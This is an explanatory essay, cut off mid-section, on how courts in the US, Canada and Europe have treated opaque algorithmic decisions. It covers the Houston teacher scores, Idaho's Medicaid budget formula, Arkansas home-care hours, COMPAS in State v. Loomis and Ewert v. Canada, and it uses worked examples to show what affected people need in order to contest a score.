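# How courts have handled opaque algorithmic decisions, and what their rulings mean for governing opaque AI

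## Opaque decisions and the legal tools for challenging them

Public authorities in many countries use software to decide, or help decide, who receives a benefit, how much tax a household owes and how strictly to supervise an offender. In *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (2024), Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, described automated decision-making as already prevalent in many areas of public administration and warned that digital government can increase the state's power over the individual. Since the late 2000s, people affected by such decisions have gone to court in Europe, North America, Australia and South Africa, often complaining that they could not find out how the software had reached its result. A decision is opaque when the people it affects, or the officials responsible for it, cannot discover how it was made. Judges have mostly dealt with opacity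 by applying legal rules developed for human officials.

In a hypothetical case, Mrs Dunn receives a housing benefit of 600 euros a month. She learns by letter that it will fall to 350 because her file has a risk score of 71, and the benefits office cuts payments on every file that scores 70 or more. She calls the office to ask why her score is 71, but the caseworker does not know, because the score comes from software.

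### Three kinds of opacity

The caseworker's ignorance could have several causes. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguishes three of them: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical literacy, and the complexity of the model.

The first source of opacity is secrecy. The vendor may have sold the software on condition that the office keep the formula confidential, or the office may withhold it for fear that claimants will game it. In either case, somebody can answer Mrs Dunn's question, so the remedy is disclosure, either to her or, where the secret deserves protection, to a judge or an expert who must keep it confidential.

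Disclosure doesn't help her if she can't understand code, even if the office sends her four thousand lines of source code, the human-readable instructions of the program. She needs an expert who can read the code or an office with a duty to explain it in plain language, and the caseworker needs much the same help.

Opacity is hardest to address when it comes from complexity. The software may have so many interacting parameters that even its engineers, with full access, cannot say why a file scored 71 rather than 60. A court cannot order an agency to hand over an explanation that nobody has, but it can ask for validation, meaning tests of whether the outputs are accurate for the people and purpose at hand. It can also require a simpler model or forbid the agency from using the current one for that decision. In practice the causes of opacity overlap, and an agency that blames complexity may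 never have asked its vendor for the formula.

### Rule-based programs, scores and trained models

The kind of opacity a claimant faces depends largely on the type of software. A rule-based program follows steps that a person wrote, such as subtracting half of any monthly income above 1,200 euros from the benefit. Anyone who has the rules and the claimant's data can redo the calculation by hand. The result can still be wrong because a programmer misread the statute or because the income figure belongs to someone else, but someone who checks the rules and the data can find the error.

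A statistical score uses weights that an analyst has estimated from past cases. Suppose that this formula lies behind Mrs Dunn's letter:

score = 20 + 15 × (changes of address in two years) + 0.5 × (weeks since last wage)

With two changes of address and 42 weeks without a wage, Mrs Dunn scores 20 + 30 + 21 = 71. The sum is as easy to check as any in a rule-based program. The weight of 15 for each change of address is harder to check, because it comes from old files in which overpayments were more common among people who had moved. That pattern is no evidence that the office overpaid her. Judging the formula requires knowing which files the analyst used, whether the people in them resemble today's claimants, and how often the score has been wrong.

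A trained model is also built from past cases, but a learning procedure sets its thousands or even billions of parameters, and hardly any of them has a meaning that an official could explain in a letter. A change of address might raise the score of young tenants, lower that of widows and make no difference above a certain income. The difference between such a model and the simpler score is one of degree. Engineers often train the model once and then leave it unchanged, so outsiders can at least probe it by changing the inputs and watching the output. Even that is unreliable with a self-learning system, which can change its own criteria without human approval, because the criteria may have changed since the test.

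Most of the systems that have reached the courts are rule-based programs or scores. Judges have therefore dealt mainly with opacity caused by secrecy or lack of expertise, in disputes where someone knew how the system reached its decision. This limits what their rulings can settle about complex models. The right to go to court does not depend on the technology, though the technology affects what a claimant can prove. Katrin Nyman-Metcalf, writing on Estonia in *Case 1 Denial of a Bonus* (2026), treats a claim over a refused payment the same way whether an algorithm or a person refused it.

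### Explaining a decision and contesting it

When Mrs Dunn asks "why", she could be asking for different kinds of explanation. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction between global explanation, which covers a system's design and the reasons for deploying it, and local explanation, which covers a single decision. A leaflet with the formula would be a global explanation, while the sum 20 + 30 + 21 is a local one. Neither explanation restores her 250 euros. To get the money back, she has to contest the decision, which requires information suited to that purpose and somebody with the power to change the result. Schmude and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in the regulation and design of AI, using as an example a French algorithm that flags welfare claimants for possible fraud. The specialists distinguished challenges in court from those outside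 it, and individual challenges from collective ones. They also thought that explanation and contestation would achieve little where the policy behind a system conflicted with the values of trustworthy AI.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes contestability from justification and recourse. Under the paper's definition, a person can contest a decision when she has information solid enough to support a demand that the office revoke or review it. She does not have to prove an error, because showing a serious possibility of one is enough to require a review. Justification requires developers and authorities to show that using the model on the whole population is defensible. Recourse is advice on what to change before the next application.

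The separation matters in practice for counterfactual explanations, which state how the result would have differed if certain facts about the person had been different. They are popular because an office can produce one without opening the model. Mrs Dunn would have kept her full benefit if she had earned a wage three weeks more recently (score 69.5). She would also have kept it with one change of address instead of two (score 56). Both statements are true, but the wage statement is recourse and amounts to telling her to find work. The address statement helps her challenge the decision, because she moved only once and the register counted a renumbering of her street as a second move. An office that chooses which statement to send can always send the one that doesn't help a challenge. Huang and Grote borrow the term "explanation hacking" for this.

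Sending more counterfactuals helps only up to a point, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of suspect features. Huang and Grote give the example of a rejected job applicant for whom being white or being a man would have made no difference on its own, but being a white man would have secured an interview. They also find counterfactuals inefficient for detecting errors in data or computation. Mrs Dunn's case supports this, since a print-out of the two addresses on file would expose the mistake faster than any statement about hypothetical scores. They propose letting people query the model themselves a limited number of times. Their analysis assumes full automation, and they concede that the problem is harder when an official considers a score before deciding, because the claimant must also find out how the official interpreted the score.

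In the United States, this is now also a question of procurement. *Challenging the Machine* (2024) came out of a January 2024 workshop on how federal agencies could develop, buy and use systems whose decisions people can genuinely challenge.

### The legal tools

American claimants rely chiefly on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the state takes away liberty or property. A benefit that someone already receives can count as property. The US Supreme Court set out a test for how much procedure the state owes in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge was receiving disability benefits when, in 1972, a state agency concluded from medical reports that he had recovered. The agency sent him its reasons, considered his reply and ended the payments. He argued that he was entitled to a hearing before the payments stopped, as the Court had required for welfare recipients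 in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

Powell weighed three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure takes that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost because disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need, the decisions relied mostly on doctors' written reports, and a claimant who won later would receive all the benefits owed.

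The reasoning gives support both to people challenging software decisions and to governments defending them. Powell counted it as a safeguard that a claimant's representative could see everything the agency had relied on, and he described the essence of due process as "notice of the case against him and opportunity to meet it". A letter containing the number 71 is poor notice by that measure. But Powell also tied the required procedure to the risk of error in typical cases rather than rare exceptions, which favours a government whose software is accurate on average. The government would still have to test the software to show that it is accurate. Powell also put little trust in bare statistics, as the reversal rates before him ranged from 3.3 to 58.6 percent, depending on who calculated them and how.

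Courts in England, Canada and Australia use the term "procedural fairness". They also ask whether the person knew the case against them and could answer it, but they don't apply Powell's three factors as such.

A related tool is the duty to give reasons. *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* (De Bellis, 2026) compares how eleven legal systems would treat a tax penalty that the authority justified only by an algorithm's output. In Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, a court would annul the penalty for lack of reasons. Dutch case law requires the authority to disclose fully and promptly the assumptions and data it used. UK law has no general duty to give reasons, but courts have developed a duty based on fairness, and any reasons must be "proper, adequate and intelligible". German and Estonian courts would reach a similar result through the law of evidence, because the authority would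 have to prove its case.

A legality challenge, by contrast, requires no view into the software, because a public body may do only what the law empowers it to do. If the housing statute makes the benefit depend on income and rent, a cut based on changes of address is unlawful, even if the score predicts overpayment well. Mrs Dunn needs only the statute and enough of the calculation to see that the office applied a different rule. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) makes a broader version of this argument. In judicial review, courts examine mainly how a public decision was made and seldom its merits. Judges can ask whether officials considered relevant information and ignored irrelevant information when training and using a model, mostly without needing an explanation of its inner workings. The drawback is that a wrong result may survive if the process was sound.

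Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life. A state that interferes with it, for instance by linking databases about benefit claimants, needs a legal basis, a legitimate aim and a measure proportionate to that aim. Opacity can count against the state under this test. De Bellis notes that in a 2020 ruling on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, a court in The Hague held that it could not assess whether the interference was justified without information about the risk model, though it did not order the state to disclose the model. Legality and proportionality are probably the most promising tools against a model that nobody can explain, because a challenger can win on either ground without an explanation of the model.

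Data protection law applies to private companies as well as public bodies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, includes rights to information about automated decisions and to contest them. Freedom of information law gives access to documents, with wide exceptions. French law entitles people to learn how far an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, which criteria it used and how it weighted them, and in principle to see the source code. De Bellis points out that the same legislation exempts the prevention of offences, which prevents access to the code of fraud-detection systems, and that only individuals, not associations, may claim access. In Austria, trade secrets could block a request for code, but a request for figures on whom the software flags should succeed. Such figures may reveal discrimination against a group, but they would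 not show Mrs Dunn that the decision about her was based on her street.

### How the rulings were chosen and how far they bind

The following sections cover rulings on decisions that software had made or shaped, or would make or shape under a disputed law. In each case, the court either set a standard for what people must be able to understand or ruled without setting one. The rulings are not a random sample. Challengers lost several of the cases. Most concern public bodies, and a few concern private credit scoring, where the courts interpreted data protection rules that also matter for public bodies.

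Other collections select cases differently. Kiesow Cortez and Maslej's *Adjudication of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making Cases* (2023) discusses six European and American cases from 2017 to 2022, including decisions by administrative authorities. They were chosen because the uses of AI would probably have counted as high-risk under the EU's draft AI Act. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) covers 168 cases from 19 countries but does not claim to be comprehensive. Collections of judgments also miss disputes that end before a ruling. *Data Justice Stories* (2022) recounts how Foxglove, a British legal non-profit, challenged an algorithm at the Home Office, and the department stopped using it rather than defend it in court, so the challenge succeeded without setting a precedent.

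The rulings also differ in legal force. A supreme court's judgment binds the lower courts in common-law countries and carries great weight in civil-law ones such as Italy and Spain. A trial court's ruling binds the parties, and other judges may follow it. An interim order, such as an injunction that continues a benefit until trial, rests on a provisional view of the case. In a settlement, the agency agrees to change something, and no court decides whether the law required the change. Several of the best-known American rulings on benefits software come from trial courts, as does the SyRI judgment.

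## Houston, Idaho and Arkansas: teachers and Medicaid patients who could not check a calculation

Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston Independent School District rated many of its teachers partly by a score that neither they nor the district could check. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas decided which of their claims could go to trial in his *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). No court in his federal circuit had faced the issue before.

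### How Houston scored its teachers

The number came from the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), which the district licensed from the software company SAS. Amrein-Beardsley and Collins (2012), in *The SAS Education Value-Added Assessment System (SAS® EVAAS®)*, called it the most widely used system of its kind in the country. EVAAS is a value-added model, which tries to estimate how much a teacher contributes to pupils' progress. Roughly speaking, it compared the average test-score growth of a teacher's pupils with the state average for the same grade or course. SAS then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, to get a "Teacher Gain Index". A teacher with an index of 2 or more was "well above" expectations, one between -1 and 1 showed no detectable difference, and one below -2 was "well below".

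Pupils' performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal until 2014 and 30 percent in 2014–15. In 2012 the district also made low value-added scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract, and it aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. According to its figures, only 20 to 25 percent of those teachers left each year in the school years from 2011 to 2014.

The district said it had dismissed nobody on the score alone. Smith found otherwise based on the record, which included letters telling four teachers that the board had accepted a recommendation to terminate them for poor pupil progress "as reflected by value-added scores". The union's president had identified twelve members who lost their contracts over low scores. All twelve resigned, retired or moved to other posts before a termination hearing. The case could still proceed because the plaintiffs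 wanted an injunction rather than damages, and a realistic threat to their jobs was enough to seek one.

### The right to check a score

Under the case law that bound Smith, a school district must tell a teacher why it is dismissing her in enough detail for her to show any error. He therefore asked whether a teacher could show an error in an EVAAS score. By "accuracy" he meant only that SAS had followed its own formula, with the right data and working software, not that the formula measured good teaching.

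The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. SAS treated its algorithms and source code as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district, which did not audit the scores or pay anyone else to do so. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would get, but he could not reproduce the scores either.

Smith relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over positive drug tests. They could not have their samples retested because the samples no longer existed. They had learned how the laboratory worked and cross-examined its director, but the appeals court held that due process entitled them to test the result for themselves. Smith thought the information Houston's teachers had, a general description of EVAAS and a list of the pupils linked to them, was no better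 than what the controllers had received.

The district replied that the Constitution does not require a teacher to be able to replicate a score to the last decimal. But the teachers' expert pointed out that, under the district's own categories, a teacher who scored -2.01 received a different rating from one who scored -1.99. Finding a mistake might not have helped a teacher much, because the district had told teachers that it could not correct one score without paying SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's scores.

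Under the resulting standard of intelligibility, a person facing dismissal over a score must be able to verify or replicate it, alone or through an expert. This goes further than a right to an explanation. Among the resolved cases in *Beyond Explanation*, challengers with some access to evidence won 101 of 109, and those with none won 1 of 11. *Beyond Explanation* attributes much of the gap to selection, since cases that reach court with evidence in hand are not typical, and eleven cases is a very small sample. The figures are at most consistent with Smith's view that access matters.

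His ruling was also provisional, because he refused to dismiss the procedural claim and left it for trial. His language suggested that the district would have struggled to win there.

### What the vendor could keep secret

The district argued that the teachers had no right to put SAS out of business by forcing it to publish its methods. Smith agreed but still ruled against the district, writing that SAS's trade secrets did not entitle a public employer to violate its employees' rights. If an agency's use of a secret algorithm for high-stakes employment decisions violates due process, he wrote, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

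The vendor's secrecy thus harms the public body that bought the software. If the vendor discloses nothing, the district may be unable to use the scores to dismiss teachers. Smith's reasoning would not obviously stop a school from using the same scores to decide who might benefit from coaching. A district that wants to dismiss teachers based on their scores has good reason to negotiate access for those teachers before it signs the contract.

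The teachers' challenge to the quality of EVAAS failed. They argued that the scores were volatile, biased against teachers of certain kinds of classes and inconsistent with other measures of good teaching. Using the scores, they said, violated "substantive" due process, which forbids arbitrary government action whatever the procedure. Under the very lenient test for such claims, a policy survives if a rational official could believe that it advances a legitimate aim. One of the teachers' experts had accepted that EVAAS scores correlate with teachers' effect on test results, and courts in Florida and Tennessee cases had already upheld similar models. Smith concluded that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". He also rejected the claims that the system was too vague and that it denied teachers equal protection.

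The parties settled in October 2017 without a trial, and the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The district also promised not to use value-added scores to terminate a teacher as long as she cannot independently test or challenge the score, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from AFT, the national teachers' union. This promise was the more important term because the district had already let its SAS contract lapse in 2016. It makes Smith's standard a contractual duty, but only for Houston.

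Disputes over teacher evaluation continued after the federal case ended. Texas replaced the district's elected board and appointed a new superintendent in June 2023, according to the University of Houston's *Houston ISD Takeover* (2026). That August, a county judge temporarily halted a later evaluation system. Community Impact's *Harris County judge issues temporary order halting Houston ISD evaluation system* (2023) reports that the union objected that teachers had been excluded from the process, and that the lawsuit also alleged the criteria were unclear.

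### What it takes to find one error

A simplified version of the Houston score makes the standard concrete. Suppose that Ms Hale's 20 pupils gained 3.9 points on average, the state average was 6.0 and the standard error was 1.0. Her index is

(3.9 − 6.0) / 1.0 = −2.1

which puts her in the lowest category. But a clerk had entered one pupil's previous result as 74 when it was 64. That pupil gained ten points more than the file shows, which raises the class average by half a point to 4.4. If the standard error stays the same, the corrected index is −1.6, and she leaves the lowest category.

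To find this mistake, Ms Hale needs the formula and each of her pupils' past and present scores. Houston's teachers could see at most the records of some of their pupils. Now suppose that her pupils' data are right but the state average is wrong because another district sent in a faulty file. The average should be 5.7, which would make her index −1.8. She could not discover this from her own class's records and would need the scores of the pupils in the comparison group. Smith recognised this dependence when he wrote that the accuracy of one score hinged on the accuracy of all. If the software departs from its own formula, she also needs the equations and the code. In practice, only an expert with access to the full data, probably under a duty of confidentiality, could check the calculation.

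### Idaho: a budget cut without a reason

Idaho's formula was much easier to follow, once the state released it. The state's Medicaid programme, which provides public health cover for people on low incomes, pays for support that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. Each participant receives an annual budget. To set it, an assessor records answers to questions about the person's needs, and software starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer.

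In 2011 the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare changed the formula, and many budgets fell. The letters gave the new amount and its sources, the needs inventory and a review of the file, but no reason for the cut. The ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented the participants, says on its case page, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, that the department called its reasons "trade secrets" and refused to disclose the formula. Twelve participants sued in January 2012, and the case later became a class action for all of the programme's roughly 3,300 participants.

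The department agreed to a court order that restored the plaintiffs' earlier budgets and gave them access to documents. The *Preliminary Injunction* listed successive versions of the budget tool and the department's analyses of it. When the trial judge, B. Lynn Winmill, extended the protection to the whole class, the department appealed. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the extension in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). It held that participants had a property interest in their benefits and were likely to succeed, because an agency must give its reasons "in sufficient detail that the affected party can prepare a responsive defense". The department had argued that a lower budget took nothing away, since a participant could appeal. The judges thought it illogical that the availability of a hearing should remove the right to the information needed to prepare for it.

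The figures for one plaintiff, K.C., show what "sufficient detail" involves. For 2011–12 the software started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation. That came to $30,167.94 before adjustments for her other needs. If the assessor had entered the wrong living situation, K.C. could have spotted it on the calculation sheet. But she could not have learned from a single year's sheet why the total had changed. Before July 2011 the starting sum was $54,965.65, more than $30,000 higher. The department had also changed the weights and stopped counting help with mobility. She would have needed the sheets and weights for both years to separate a change in her needs from a change in the formula.

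This helps explain why Winmill rejected a revised notice in 2012 even though the department proposed to attach each participant's full calculation. Participants could have checked the calculation and still not known why the result was lower than before. He rejected a third version in 2016 because an assessor could tick a box saying she had "verified" an improvement without saying how.

### What the Idaho records showed

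By 2016 the plaintiffs had the data behind the tool and had questioned the department's analyst under oath. Winmill set out their findings in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). The department had started with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010 and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. In 643 of the rest, the Medicaid number matched nothing in the department's systems. Other records contained impossible values, including a $24 million budget for one person. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original total. (Winmill put the loss at 66 percent, which is consistent with counting only from the records left after the first 1,300 were discarded.) One region was substantially underrepresented.

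The department replied that 733 records were enough for statistical significance. Winmill answered that so many known errors suggested unknown ones and poor quality control. Department staff estimated that the tool gave too little to 10 to 15 percent of participants, or hundreds of people. Staff had raised 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered by hand, but the department later abolished that review. It had never checked how many budgets were too low, and a manager testified that, on legal advice, it had stopped plans for testing while the lawsuit was pending.

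Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived participants of their property and therefore violated due process. Smith did not go that far a year later in Houston, where evidence of poor quality did not defeat the scores. Much of the difference was probably due to the evidence each side had. Idaho's plaintiffs could point to specific faults in the data and to the department's own estimates of the tool's error rate, while Houston's teachers had to argue without seeing how their scores were calculated. Winmill awarded the Idaho plaintiffs about $400,000 in interim legal fees and wrote that understanding the budget tool had been crucial to their success.

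He gave the department 90 days to file four plans:

- to let participants see the parts of the assessment booklet they needed to challenge a cut, and use them at a hearing;
- to find each participant a competent person who would commit to helping with an appeal;
- to define "health and safety", the undefined standard that a participant had to meet to get a higher budget;
- to improve the budget tool and test it regularly.

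The requirement of a helper addresses the problem that some participants could not appeal on their own, even with disclosure. Almost 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian, and a service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice. When a lawyer asked how the department made sure that people without family or a willing volunteer could appeal, a manager said, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

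### A second secret, and fourteen years of delay

The publisher that owned the assessment booklet feared losing sales if participants could copy it. Unlike Smith, who ruled later, Winmill ordered the department to give participants access. He suggested protecting the publisher by disclosing only the relevant pages, under a protective order. Participants needed the booklet to check for mistakes, because assessors copied scores by hand from many pages onto worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

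In January 2017 Winmill approved a settlement that required the department to build a new tool, with the goal of finishing in two years. In the meantime, participants could return to their earlier budgets if those were higher. The department chose an assessment called the Supports Intensity Scale, but its publisher, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, refused to let participants see the manual.

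The department asked the court to let it withhold the manual from participants and offered them a detailed notice instead, with every item, every rating and the scoring key. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho refused in her *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023). Only the manual set out what an assessor should consider in choosing a rating, so a participant might need it to cross-examine the assessor. Dale suggested releasing it on conditions, or giving participants an independent assessor who had access to it, but did not require the department to give it to everyone. The publisher sold copies on its website but would not allow participants to have the manual under any circumstances.

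The publisher then stopped working with Idaho. It kept its secret and the state could not use the tool, which is roughly where Smith's reasoning had left Houston. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Winmill held the department in civil contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline. He faulted it for postponing the launch without asking him for more time, not for choosing the tool, since a working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had reviewed the options and nobody seems to have foreseen the problem. He declined to impose further changes, remarking that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements", but ordered the department to pay for a year of monitoring by the plaintiffs' lawyers.

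In November 2024, the court appointed a special master, an expert who is helping the parties find another tool. The ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) announced public sessions that September on how the state would choose one. In January 2026, a budget paper in the Idaho Legislature's records, *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026), described the department as "back to square one". The paper attributes this to a court order to find a different model, whereas Winmill's account gives the publisher's withdrawal as the main reason. By then, fourteen years after the lawsuit began, the participants had won nearly every major ruling, but the tool they had challenged still had no replacement.

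### Arkansas: a win on rulemaking

Arkansas recipients stopped a similar cut without having to prove anything about how the software worked. Until 2016, state nurses used their professional judgment to decide how many hours of home care Medicaid would fund for people with severe physical disabilities. The Department of Human Services then replaced their judgment with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorted people into groups by their assessment answers and assigned each group a number of hours. Bradley Ledgerwood and other recipients sued after their hours fell sharply.

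In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state supreme court upheld a temporary order against using the algorithm to cut the plaintiffs' hours. State law requires an agency to announce a proposed rule and describe its substance so that the public can comment. The department's announcement had not disclosed that the algorithm would replace nurses' judgment, so the court found that the plaintiffs were likely to win on that ground. The judges did not need to decide whether a recipient could understand or check the result.

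A challenger needs little more than the published announcement to make this argument, so it is useful against software of any complexity. But the defect is also easier for the agency to fix, because the agency could bring back the same algorithm by properly announcing the rule. Arkansas instead replaced the assessment system in *Ledgerwood* with a different one in 2019, which led to new litigation.

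In *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), recipients who lost their home care under the new system sued department officials personally. American officials are usually immune from such claims unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit treated as clearly established the right to a notice explaining why benefits are ending, and allowed the claim over defective notices to proceed. The court did not find the officials liable, but its decision gives officials who approve such notices a personal incentive to make sure the notices contain usable reasons, whatever software produced the result.

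## Wisconsin and Canada: risk scores for offenders

Risk scores for offenders usually affect people less directly than Houston's teacher scores or Idaho's budget formula, because a judge or prison official reads them alongside a criminal record and other reports before deciding. That made it easier for Wisconsin's highest court to accept a secret score in 2016. Two years later, Canada's highest court ruled on a problem unrelated to secrecy. It faulted the federal prison service for relying on scores without checking that they were valid for Indigenous prisoners.

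### What Eric Loomis could see

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Before sentencing, the trial judge ordered a background report. *State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, noted that such reports increasingly contained risk assessments. Loomis's assessment came from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which the company Northpointe had designed to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders.

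COMPAS compares information from an offender's criminal file and an interview with data on other offenders. It produces a chart with three bars, each on a scale of one to ten, for the risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The two sentences added up to six years in prison and five years under supervision.

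Loomis and the judge both saw the chart and a list of 21 questions with his answers. The list recorded, for example, 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Neither knew how COMPAS weighted the answers, because Northpointe treated that as a trade secret. A defence expert testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

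Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing on due process grounds. He argued that he could not check the accuracy of a secret calculation, that a score derived from group data denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS improperly took his sex into account.

### Why the court allowed the score

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), without a dissent. The justices agreed that defendants have a right to accurate information at sentencing and may check the background report. But in the earlier cases Loomis cited, the defendants never saw the reports that judges used, while Loomis had the same copy as the judge. He could correct any wrong answer and argue that other facts made the score misleading.

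The justices accepted that a sentence based mainly on group data would raise due process problems. The Department of Corrections acknowledged that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a record of failed supervision would score medium or high for violence even without having committed a violent offence. But the justices thought a judge who weighed the score with other evidence could still tailor the sentence to the individual. They also held that including sex made the predictions more accurate, since men reoffend more often on average. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, so they did not apply the stricter rules on sex discrimination to that reasoning.

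The trial judge's later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS also hurt Loomis's case. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score.

### Correct answers and a wrong score

The ruling on accuracy depends on the idea that a defendant can protect himself by checking the inputs. A made-up formula shows where this fails. Suppose that a tool adds 0.2 points for each earlier arrest and 0.6 for each arrest on probation. Loomis's report listed 12 and 4, which would give him

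12 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8

If a programmer had swapped the two weights, he would instead get

12 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.2 = 8.0

Loomis would see a score of 8 and two correct answers, and nothing in the report would reveal the mistake. The comparison group poses the same difficulty as it did in Houston. Checking inputs is still worthwhile because clerical errors are common, but it can't catch other kinds of error.

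Loomis believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared men with men and women with women. Neither side could prove its version, and the justices ruled on the use of sex without knowing which was right. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a concurrence that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". (*Beyond Explanation* attributes the remark to the court as a whole.) Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court had refused it over her objection.

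COMPAS would have failed the verification standard that a federal judge applied in Houston a year later. As a compromise, *Beyond Explanation* proposes a right to query the system with changed inputs, much as Huang and Grote suggest. A defendant could then discover that one more arrest counted three times as much as one more arrest on probation, while the vendor kept its code secret.

### Warnings as a remedy

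The Wisconsin Supreme Court instead required a written notice in every background report that contains a COMPAS assessment. The notice must tell the judge that:

- the vendor has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weights factors and calculates scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
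- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change;
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

The notice must also list the limits on how judges may use the score. A judge may not use it to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence.

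These limits are hard to apply. The ruling also lets judges use a low score to divert someone from prison, and consider any score when assessing whether supervision would be safe. For an offender on the border between prison and probation, deciding whether supervision would be safe is the same as deciding whether to imprison him. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in her own opinion by writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, but an appeal court would struggle to tell which a judge had done.

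Loomis's sentencing suggests that a warning may achieve little, although one hearing cannot show how judges generally respond to warnings. His background report already stated that risk scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless called them "factors in determining the appropriate sentence", and the judge cited them when he ruled out probation. The justices concluded that the judge had given them little or no weight, relying partly on what he said after Loomis had challenged the sentence. The case also shows how hard it is to prove that a judge disregarded a warning, because an appeal court can check that the warning is in the file but can't easily contradict a judge who says that the score made no difference.

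The notice also gives judges no guidance on how far to discount a score. The research before the court conflicted. A 2007 study for California's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among its inmates. The department's 2010 study called the tool reliable, although the tool's violence scale missed the conventional threshold for accuracy. The news organisation ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants in a Florida county as higher risk far more often than white ones, which Northpointe disputed. Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would at least have given an appeal court some reasoning to examine. The majority expected officials to update the warnings as new research appeared, but it did not order Wisconsin to carry out the missing validation study.

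### Canada's unproven tools

The Correctional Service of Canada had a similar gap in its evidence. Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis (one of Canada's Indigenous peoples), was serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder. He challenged five psychological and actuarial tools. An actuarial tool estimates a person's risk from statistics on earlier offenders. The five were:

- the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which psychologists designed to detect psychopathy but also use to assess the risk of reoffending;
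- the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide, which both assess the risk of violent reoffending;
- the Static-99, which estimates the probability of sexual and violent reoffending;
- the Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender, which assesses the risk of sexual reoffending in connection with treatment.

Prison officials had considered results from some of these tools when they set Ewert's security level, refused him escorted leave and decided whether to recommend parole. Ewert argued that researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, and that no research confirmed that they were valid for people like him. His expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, thought the tools were more likely than not to work somewhat differently for Indigenous prisoners, but he could not say whether the bias was tolerable or profound.

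Canadian law requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that information it uses about an offender is "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held by seven to two that this duty extended to whether a score measured what it was supposed to measure. The two dissenting judges agreed with the government that the service only had to record the scores correctly. The government had also argued that the tools were useful because they gave objective information. Justice Richard Wagner, writing for the majority, reasoned that if their value lay in scientific validation, the service had all the more reason to make sure that they were accurate.

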